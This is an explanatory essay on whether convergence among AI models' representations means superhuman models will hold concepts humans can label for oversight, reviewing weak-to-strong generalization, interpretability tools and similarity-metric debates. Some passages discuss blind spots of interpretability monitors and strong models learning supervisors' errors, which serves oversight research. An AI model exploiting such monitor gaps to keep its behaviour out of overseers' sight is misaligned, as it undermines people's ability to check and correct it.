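# Does convergence among AI models imply that superhuman models share concepts humans can label?

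## The argument from convergence to supervising superhuman models

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in more similar ways as AI models improve. For example, two networks with different designs and training data may both place a photograph of a husky closer to one of a wolf than to one of a tractor. Some researchers predict from this that models more capable than any person will still have concepts that people can recognise and label, so people could supervise the models by drawing out those concepts. Whether convergence supports this prediction depends on further claims about people, training data and labels.

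The prediction matters because people will increasingly have to judge work they cannot fully check. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. This works while raters can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Reviewers can still rate the code and the answers, but some ratings will be wrong, and the errors will follow a pattern because each reviewer will keep missing the same kinds of flaw.

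### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 nobody could test oversight on a broadly superhuman model, because none existed. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a much larger one to stand in for the superhuman system. Both models were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a large general body of text. The researchers fine-tuned the small model, or trained it further, on correct labels for a single task. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the large pretrained model on correct labels. Its score gave a ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with error-free supervision.

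Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 0.415.

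The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor (roughly at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model) and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were near in size. The poorest results came from reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Developers use reward models to turn human ratings into a training signal, so this was the task closest to real oversight.

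Later work has raised the scores without establishing how far the results generalize. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to search for better methods on two small open models. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for two of the human researchers after a week of tuning earlier methods. However, the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and nobody supervising a superhuman model would have such a server. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was within the noise. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) also warns that averages can hide cases where a strong model becomes confidently wrong on exactly the examples in the weak model's blind spots.

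### Why the gains suggest elicitation

Averaging out errors could partly explain why a student outperforms the labels it learns from. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a weak model's, the student did substantially better than the labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. A weak model's errors do have a pattern, and a large network has ample capacity to fit it, yet large students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than small students did.

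Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given the large model a good representation of the task, so the labels only had to indicate which task was wanted. On this view, a model that can write complicated code should already encode something about whether code follows instructions. The elicitation reading is that weak-to-strong gains come from drawing out what the strong model already represents. Optimists who accept this reading expect human supervision to draw out what superhuman models represent in the same way.

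Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the role of pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot to judge which replies were more harmless or more helpful, using labels from a supervisor model with about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, essentially failed to outperform the supervisor. Later ones did outperform it, with gains that eventually levelled off. The snapshots within each family had the same design and size, so the difference probably came from pretraining.

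*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the idea. It treats a task as a direction in a space of *d* dimensions. The strong model starts with a smaller subspace, of *s* dimensions, that contains the right direction, but it does not yet have the direction itself. The paper proves that training on the outputs of a good enough weak model finds the direction, with a number of examples that grows as *s*^(3/2), whatever the size of *d*. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, the strong model needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a learner without the subspace would need at least 10,000.

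Both the theorem and the optimistic reading assume that the target lies inside the subspace. If a model has no representation of "this code contains a back door", labels marking back doors cannot elicit one. The model must learn the concept from the labels, including the ones the reviewers got wrong.

It also has to be easier for the strong model to use the concept than to copy the supervisor's mistakes. In one test, Burns and colleagues put the weak model's answer in every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

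In most of these experiments, the large model very probably held the right concept, because people had written about it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in their tests almost certainly appear, in some form, in GPT-4's training text, but people may not have written about what a superhuman model knows. The photograph experiment partly addresses this problem, since the strong vision model had seen no category labels in pretraining, but the categories were still ones that people use.

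### Representations, features and ways to read them

Researchers test whether a model holds a concept by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A **representation** is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input, or the function that produces that vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function from inputs to lists of numbers. Real networks use thousands of numbers per input, but a simplified network with two might turn "the dog slept" into (0.9, 0.1), "a puppy dozed" into (0.8, 0.2) and "interest rates rose" into (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.74 for the two dog sentences, and 0.18 for the first dog sentence and the one about interest rates. A second network could produce quite different numbers and still rate the dog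 sentences as more similar. Studies of convergence compare these similarities across networks rather than the raw numbers.

A **feature** is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some property of the input. In the example, the first number is high for animals and low for finance, so it acts as an animal feature. In a large network, a feature is often a direction across many units.

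A **probe** is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations. For the three sentences, the rule "animal if the first number exceeds 0.5" would work as a probe. Burns and colleagues trained probes with correct labels on the final activations of a large model and got 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% when they fine-tuned the whole model on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training a new probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the true distinction easier to read from the activations, as one would expect on the elicitation reading.

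Yao and colleagues also found that snapshots performed better under weak supervision when a probe could read the relevant concept from them more accurately. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in that performance (R² ≈ 0.90). Probe accuracy and performance both improve during pretraining, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

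Unlike a probe, a **sparse autoencoder** doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For a sentence about a puppy asleep on a bridge, it might use three features out of 20,000, one that responds to dogs, one to sleep and one to bridges. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to say what it stands for. They do not always succeed, and the worry is that they would succeed less often with superhuman models.

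### The five premises

The elicitation reading takes for granted that the strong model holds the concept. For today's models, human text makes that plausible. For superhuman models the optimist needs another reason, and convergence is a natural candidate. Written out in full, the argument from convergence has five premises:

1. Capable models converge in their representations.
2. What they share is also shared by people.
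3. The structure of the world causes this convergence; shared human data and shared design do not.
4. The cause keeps working beyond human competence, and the human concepts survive there.
5. Human labels can pick out the concepts that overseers need.

If all five hold, superhuman models will contain human-labelable concepts, and overseers will be able to reach those concepts by labelling examples. A human-labelable concept is a distinction that people can apply correctly to examples, even if they have no word for it.

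The argument starts from the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' claim that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging to one shared statistical model of reality. Agreement among models doesn't show that they share concepts with people, so the argument also needs premise 2. For example, two vision models would count as similar if both relied on a statistic of surface texture that no human viewer notices.

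The argument needs premise 3 because today's agreement among models could have two causes. Models may agree because they have all learned the structure of the world, or because they were trained on the same human-written web pages and have similar designs. Only the first cause gives a reason to expect agreement from a model that learned mainly by experiment or by playing against itself. If the cause is human data, models trained on human text might well keep human concepts, but convergence would no longer be a reason to expect those concepts in models trained some other way.

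Premise 4 makes two claims, and the first could be true without the second. A model might represent the world more and more accurately and, for that reason, stop using the categories people use. Naturalists once grouped whales with fish, for example, but stopped as they learned more about biology.

Even if a concept survives in superhuman models, overseers cannot use it unless they can distinguish it from similar concepts. Labels for "this code is safe" may fit "a reviewer would approve this code" just as well, since the two differ only when the reviewer is mistaken.

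### Who relies on the argument, and who resists it

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, bases this argument on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners arrive at the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. If the hypothesis is right, the site argues, a very powerful AI would think in concepts that humans can understand, and nothing fundamental would prevent humans from interpreting a superintelligence. The site also concedes that there are no data on generally superhuman systems and that the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition.

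*Convergence of abstractions*, a statement of one research group's agenda, makes a weaker claim. It says that the more the environment determines which abstractions a learner forms, the easier it should be to translate a network's internals into human terms and to point an AI at human values. It also says this is far from a sufficient plan for safety. Burns and colleagues mention the hypothesis too, crediting it to the researcher John Wentworth, but they base their own hope on what the strong model has learned in pretraining.

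Critics object to different steps of the argument. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, from the Swiss university EPFL, questions how much models converge. It reports consistent evidence of local convergence, but not of global alignment, across language, vision and video models. *An Ontology of Representations* criticizes the philosophy behind the platonic hypothesis, which it says assumes that a bias towards simple representations leads to true ones and that higher-level phenomena follow in principle from lower-level laws. A reader who doubts either assumption has less reason to expect a superhuman model's concepts to match our own.

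Burns and colleagues themselves have doubts about the last two premises. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could easily learn a supervisor's judgements, including the errors, instead of the truth. Nobody yet knows how developers will build superhuman models, and Burns and colleagues allow that such models could generalise in qualitatively different ways from today's.

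## What counts as a concept that humans can label

The argument from convergence concludes that superhuman models will contain human-labelable concepts. Some distinctions come easily to people, while others take teaching or may be out of reach. Four grades matter for supervision:

1. Named concepts: people have a word for the distinction, such as "dog" or "refusal".
2. Sortable concepts: people have no word for it but can already sort examples by it.
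3. Teachable concepts: people cannot sort examples by it yet, but could learn to.
4. Unteachable concepts: no feasible teaching would enable people to sort examples by it.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that English has no concise word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company. An English speaker could probably still tell which photographs of dinner parties show it, which would make it a sortable concept.

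The clearest cases of teachable concepts come from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes teaching four top grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed to another person or program to help with a task. For example, knowing what a beak is helps someone identify birds. The paper also borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. An idea inside a world champion's zone may lie far outside a club player's, so a concept can be teachable to one labeller but not another.

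It is harder to show that a concept can't be taught. Hewitt and colleagues suggest adversarial examples as a possible case. These are inputs with a change that looks meaningless to people but drastically alters a model's response. Changing a single word in a prompt can be enough. People do not yet know how to reason about such changes, but that may only be because nobody has found the right way to teach them.

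Named and sortable concepts are enough for supervision by labels, as long as people can apply them to the examples in question. "Back door" is a named concept, but a programmer who can spot one in 20 lines of code may miss it in a million lines. A teachable concept is enough only after somebody has found it, taught it to the labellers and checked that they learned it. If the concept exists only inside a superhuman model, people have to learn it from the model, so overseers would need some way to read the model before they could label anything. Nobody can produce labels for an unteachable concept, so labels cannot convey it.

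### Shared concepts and machine-only concepts

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote both papers, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. The overlap, H ∩ M, contains the concepts both have, H − M those only humans have, and M − H those only machines have. Named and sortable concepts belong to H. A teachable concept can start in M − H and move into the overlap as people learn it.

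A concept that looks shared may still differ in detail. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from the human one. Premise 2 helps overseers only if the human and machine versions agree on the cases overseers care about, which a general resemblance doesn't guarantee.

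Hewitt and colleagues also reject what they call automatic convergence, the view that larger models and datasets will eventually close the gap between human and machine understanding. They expect superhuman machines to widen the gap, since by definition these machines will do things people don't know how to do. However, superhuman ability does not always require new concepts. Schut and colleagues say it could come from computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. Early chess engines, for example, relied on human knowledge and were strong because of the number of moves they could examine.

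Even if M − H grows, the overlap need not shrink. A model could acquire thousands of concepts that no person has and still keep the concept "this answer misleads the user". For the argument from convergence to work, the overlap must still include the concepts that overseers use, but the model can also have many concepts outside the overlap.

### Readable, stored and used

Researchers who report that a model "has" a concept may mean that a probe can read it from the activations, that the model stores it as a distinct feature, or that it affects the model's output. The first can be true without the other two. Suppose a network has one feature for red things and another for round things, each either 0 or 1. A probe that adds the two and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5 will perfectly detect things that are both red and round, although the network has no feature for that combination and the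 combination may have no effect on its output.

To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later. The calculation starts from a matrix for each layer ℓ:

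J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, and the average is over positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ therefore estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step turns the result into a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words are the reading of the activation.

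For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the concept that the lens had shown.

A test with Spanish prose gave a different result. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model now named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted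 the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

In the continuation task, "Spanish" was readable, but the model did not use that representation to choose its words. It must have used information about the language in some other form, since it still wrote Spanish. A swap can also fail because researchers picked the wrong direction, but that is unlikely here, since the same swap worked for the other questions.

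A model can also use a concept that the lens doesn't show. When the model was shown text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. The same swap then changed the answer to 65. A monitor that relied on this lens would have missed the count while the model was using it to break lines.

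### The disjunction problem

Even if a model stores and uses a feature, researchers still have to work out what it means. Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 photographs of dogs and 30 photographs of foxes at dusk. The feature could mean "dog", with the foxes as 30 mistakes, or it could mean "dog or fox at dusk", with no mistakes. Both readings fit the same responses, so researchers cannot tell from correlation alone which is right.

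The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to the platonic representation hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using the example of a horse in poor light instead of a fox. If two models both group foxes at dusk with dogs, a convergence study will find that they agree, but their agreement can't show whether they share a concept of dogs or a way of mistaking foxes for dogs. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is weaker than Huh and colleagues' strongest claim.

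Landau and Keren's remedy is to look at function. On teleosemantic theories, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped to develop, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In classical versions, that function comes from evolution. An animal's dog-detecting state means "dog" if it was useful to the animal's ancestors because it responded to dogs. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for this view. Lightning in a swamp accidentally creates an exact copy of a person, and because the copy has no evolutionary history, its thoughts would be about nothing. Language models did not evolve either, and Landau and Keren think Nicholas Shea's version suits AI better because it allows states to acquire functions through learning and feedback. On Shea's version, what a state represents also depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so they recommend studying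 the mechanisms inside models.

The dog feature's function depends on what training rewarded. If training penalised the model for calling foxes dogs, the feature's responses to foxes at dusk look like errors. If the people who supplied the labels also mistook foxes for dogs at dusk, training rewarded the model for responding to both animals, and "dog or fox at dusk" is the better reading. Function can therefore determine what a feature means, but that meaning may not be the concept the labellers had in mind.

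Overseers can often manage without a theory of meaning, because they can test a feature on more examples, such as more foxes. This test only works if people can tell foxes from dogs, and they couldn't make the equivalent distinctions in work beyond their competence.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for a model's concepts instead of looking for existing human words that fit them. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with a preferred response and a rejected one, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

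In one of their small experiments, the new word stood for an answer that the model itself would rate as good. Gemma, a Google model, answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the training pairs. After training, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the new word was used to request an "extremely" good answer, and 3.2 when it was used to request an "extremely not" good one. The gap is modest, but the "extremely not" requests sometimes produced refusals, which Gemma often rated lowest.

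In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more fully on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples for each. When they tried the words on 100 new questions, the words moved the model, on average, 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

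They then gave Gemma a questionnaire about what the words meant, and another model condensed its answers into a description of each word. The researchers put these descriptions in the prompt in place of the new words. The descriptions covered 83% of the distance on average, even though Gemma had never trained on a definition. The best single-word synonyms that Gemma offered covered only 39%.

Some of the synonyms worked on models but would puzzle a person. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4, so the two models shared a meaning for "lack" that people don't give it. Google built both models, so related training could explain the agreement, but the case still shows why premise 2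 needs its own evidence.

A new word can also let people control a concept without letting them label examples of it. The researchers trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People would struggle to judge this property by reading. Prompts with the word produced such answers about 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead. Users could request the property, but they would still need Gemini to check whether an answer had it.

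### How much of its activity a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to estimate how much of its internal activity a model can readily verbalise. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions were typically active at once. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

The researchers extracted a representation of each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about it, then split the representation into a verbalisable part, made of word directions, and a remainder. The verbalisable part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance but had a large influence on what the model reported. In one test, the model thought of an item in a category and then named it. Swapping the verbalisable part for another concept's put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials,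 compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Suppressing the strongest word directions across many layers reduced performance on two-step reasoning to near zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, compares this division to one in the human brain, where a person can describe a deliberate plan but not the processing that adjusts their posture.

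People might be able to label more than 10% of a model's concepts, because the 10% figure measures variance in activations, and an important concept may account for little of that variance. The lens also covers only single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". A more elaborate method that reads phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5, but on a rescaled measure, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Many features outside the word directions handle grammar and bookkeeping, and people have names for some of those, such as parts of speech.

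A word in the lens also doesn't guarantee that people understand the concept behind it. The researchers could not interpret some readings, and others could mislead, as "lack" would. The researchers also warn that enough training might turn a harmful behaviour into a routine that runs without these verbalisable representations, as line-breaking does.

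## How similar the representations of different models are

Premise 1 of the argument from convergence is that capable models converge in their representations. Researchers test this by giving different models the same inputs and comparing which inputs each model represents similarly.

### Kernels, CKA and nearest neighbours

A network's **kernel** is a function that takes two inputs and returns the similarity of their representations. Huh and colleagues define it as

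K(x, y) = f(x) · f(y)

where f is the representation and the dot stands for the calculation that earlier gave 0.74 for the two dog sentences. For 1,000 inputs, the kernel fills a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, whatever the size of the network, so researchers can compare the tables of any two networks.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) is a global measure, because it compares the whole tables and so uses every pair of inputs. It first subtracts the row and column averages from each table, so that the entries show which pairs are more or less similar than usual. It then measures how closely the entries in the two tables rise and fall together, much as a correlation does. The score is 1 if the centred tables match apart from overall scale, and 0 if their entries are uncorrelated.

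The **mutual nearest-neighbour score** uses only the highest entries in each row. For each input, researchers list the k most similar inputs in each model and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. Suppose k is 3, and an input's neighbours are {a, b, c} in one model and {b, c, d} in the other. The lists share b and c, so this input scores 2/3. The score for the pair of models is the average over all inputs.

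The two measures can give very different results. For example, one model might place six words on a line, with dog at 0, wolf at 1, oak at 10, pine at 11, car at 20 and truck at 21. A second model swaps the animals and the trees, so that oak is at 0, pine at 1, dog at 10 and wolf at 11. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only about 0.25, because the trees are in the middle in the first model and the animals are in the middle in the second.

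### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by their performance on a range of visual tasks and measured the neighbour score within each group, using photographs from the Places-365 collection. The models in the strongest group were the most similar to one another.

They then compared vision models with language models, most of which had been trained on only images or only text. They gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave the language models the captions, and set k to 10. The neighbour score is higher when images that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model. A language model's score with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well it predicted text. Language models that were closer to DINOv2,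 a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

Even so, the highest scores reached only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours in ten. That is more than chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.01, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference. Some of it must come from what captions omit, and they found that more detailed captions raised the scores. They also concede that some information in images or text has no counterpart in the other. For example, it would be hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph.

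Further evidence comes from "stitching", in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who successfully stitched a network trained on objects to one trained on scenes. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

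### How width and depth inflate the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values d that a model uses for each input. If two models each have thousands of units and researchers test them on only n = 1,024 inputs, many units will correlate across the models by chance. CKA squares these correlations before adding them, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and the score for unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

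This problem is much smaller for the neighbour score. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or 10/1,023 here, whatever the models' width.

Both measures give inflated scores for deeper models. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. With more pairs, the best score will tend to be higher even if every match is due to chance.

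To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score many times. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

A score below the threshold τ counts as zero. If the observed score is 0.44 and τ is 0.30, the calibrated score is (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.20. When a study reports the score for the best pair of layers, the researchers also search for the best pair in every shuffle, so that τ accounts for how much searching raises the score by chance.

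Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Other global measures lost their trends too, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances, and found no agreement between models after calibration. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

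The evidence that different models' representations are globally similar was never strong. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues themselves found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even among models of the same kind.

### Whether the correction removes too much

The correction may also remove real convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold for CKA. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the observed score does, calibration can reverse a trend. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.25. The larger model then looks less aligned, even though the pair of layers that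 set the threshold may not be the pair where the models matched.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, measuring each trend as a rank correlation with model size, which runs from −1 to 1. Calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 family. For Pythia, where the observed score grew faster than the threshold, the trend fell only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend, so it is still unclear whether global structure converges.

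The same experiments also show that, even with the neighbour score, the way data is processed can determine whether models appear to converge or diverge. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before they compare models. With clipping, middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models became more similar to vision models as size increased, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This result comes from one model family at one depth.

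### What happens in a larger collection

In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains just two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both pair them, however differently they represent cars. In a collection of millions, the models might disagree, with the vision model pairing a car with one in the same pose and the language model pairing its caption with one that describes the same make.

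In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. This is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree on neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data, such as two language models, scored much higher in the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62.

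The score did not fall when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%. The original experiment also used about the nearest 1%, since it took ten neighbours from 1,024. Koepke and colleagues therefore dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration and the global similarity that seemed to disappear both reflect agreement about broad categories.

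Shi and colleagues found a similar fall on another set of captioned images. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score for vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of the drop to a change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. Scores based on 10 and 100 neighbours were within 4% of each other when both covered the same fraction of the collection. But scores for Pythia models trained from different random starting points stayed almost flat despite the change of scale, so vision and language models do seem to differ more at close range.

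Much of the dispute is over what counts as local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, is local compared with CKA, which uses every pair. But the nearest 1% of 15 million images is 150,000 images, which is more like a category than a neighbourhood. Overseers need finer distinctions, such as between safe code and code that only looks safe to a reviewer. Both could easily fall within the same 1%, so agreement at this scale wouldn't show that two models separate them in the same way.

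Some of the evidence from Koepke and colleagues complicates their conclusion. They compared models on photographs from 1,000 categories, with captions of up to 500 words, and calculated the rank correlation between the models' lists of distances. The agreement between two good vision models set a ceiling for how much to expect. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of this ceiling across all the images, but 77–85% within single categories. If vision and language models shared only broad categories, their agreement should be weaker within a category than across all the images. By this measure, they also share some finer structure.

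In the same experiment, longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words, when agreement was still well below the ceiling. Missing detail in short captions therefore explains only part of the gap, which helps answer the question Huh and colleagues left open.

### Whether stronger models still become more alike

The strongest language model Huh and colleagues tested was Llama-3-70B. Koepke and colleagues extended the comparison to 55 language models and examined those that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. If convergence had continued, these newer models would have fallen near the line fitted to the older ones, but they did not on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school science and arithmetic. The line predicted their similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing the newer models' average for each one. Excluding models with extra training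 after pretraining did not change the result.

The older trend did partly continue on two measures closer to text prediction. It explained 30% of the variation among newer models when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 49% when they used prediction of Wikipedia text. They give these results less weight because recent models score close to the maximum on such tests.

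Better vision models might also raise the scores. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the study didn't test what happens when vision and language models improve together. A plateau against a fixed set of vision models could mean that convergence has stopped, or that those vision models are now limiting the scores.

The link between language ability and similarity also depends on the size of the collection. With a million images, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k covered the nearest 1%. Stronger language models were more like vision models in their broad groupings, but showed no sign of being more like them in their nearest neighbors.

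### Agreement about relations and agreement about distances

The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues' comparison therefore can't show which of these two differences matters.

They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many links two models shared. Like the neighbour score, this count generally rose with model size after calibration. Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, the two measures ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968).

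They then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the models. On their most lenient setting, a link that was twice as long in one model as in the other kept half its weight, and 86% of the neighbour score and 83% of the spanning-tree score remained. On a stricter setting, a mismatch of just 1% left a link with about 37% of its weight, and only about 6% of each score remained. Such a strict test is bound to lower the scores, but more significantly, larger models also lost much of their advantage over smaller ones as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

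The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so comparing spanning trees mostly repeats the neighbour score at k = 1. The remaining links, which join one cluster to another, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

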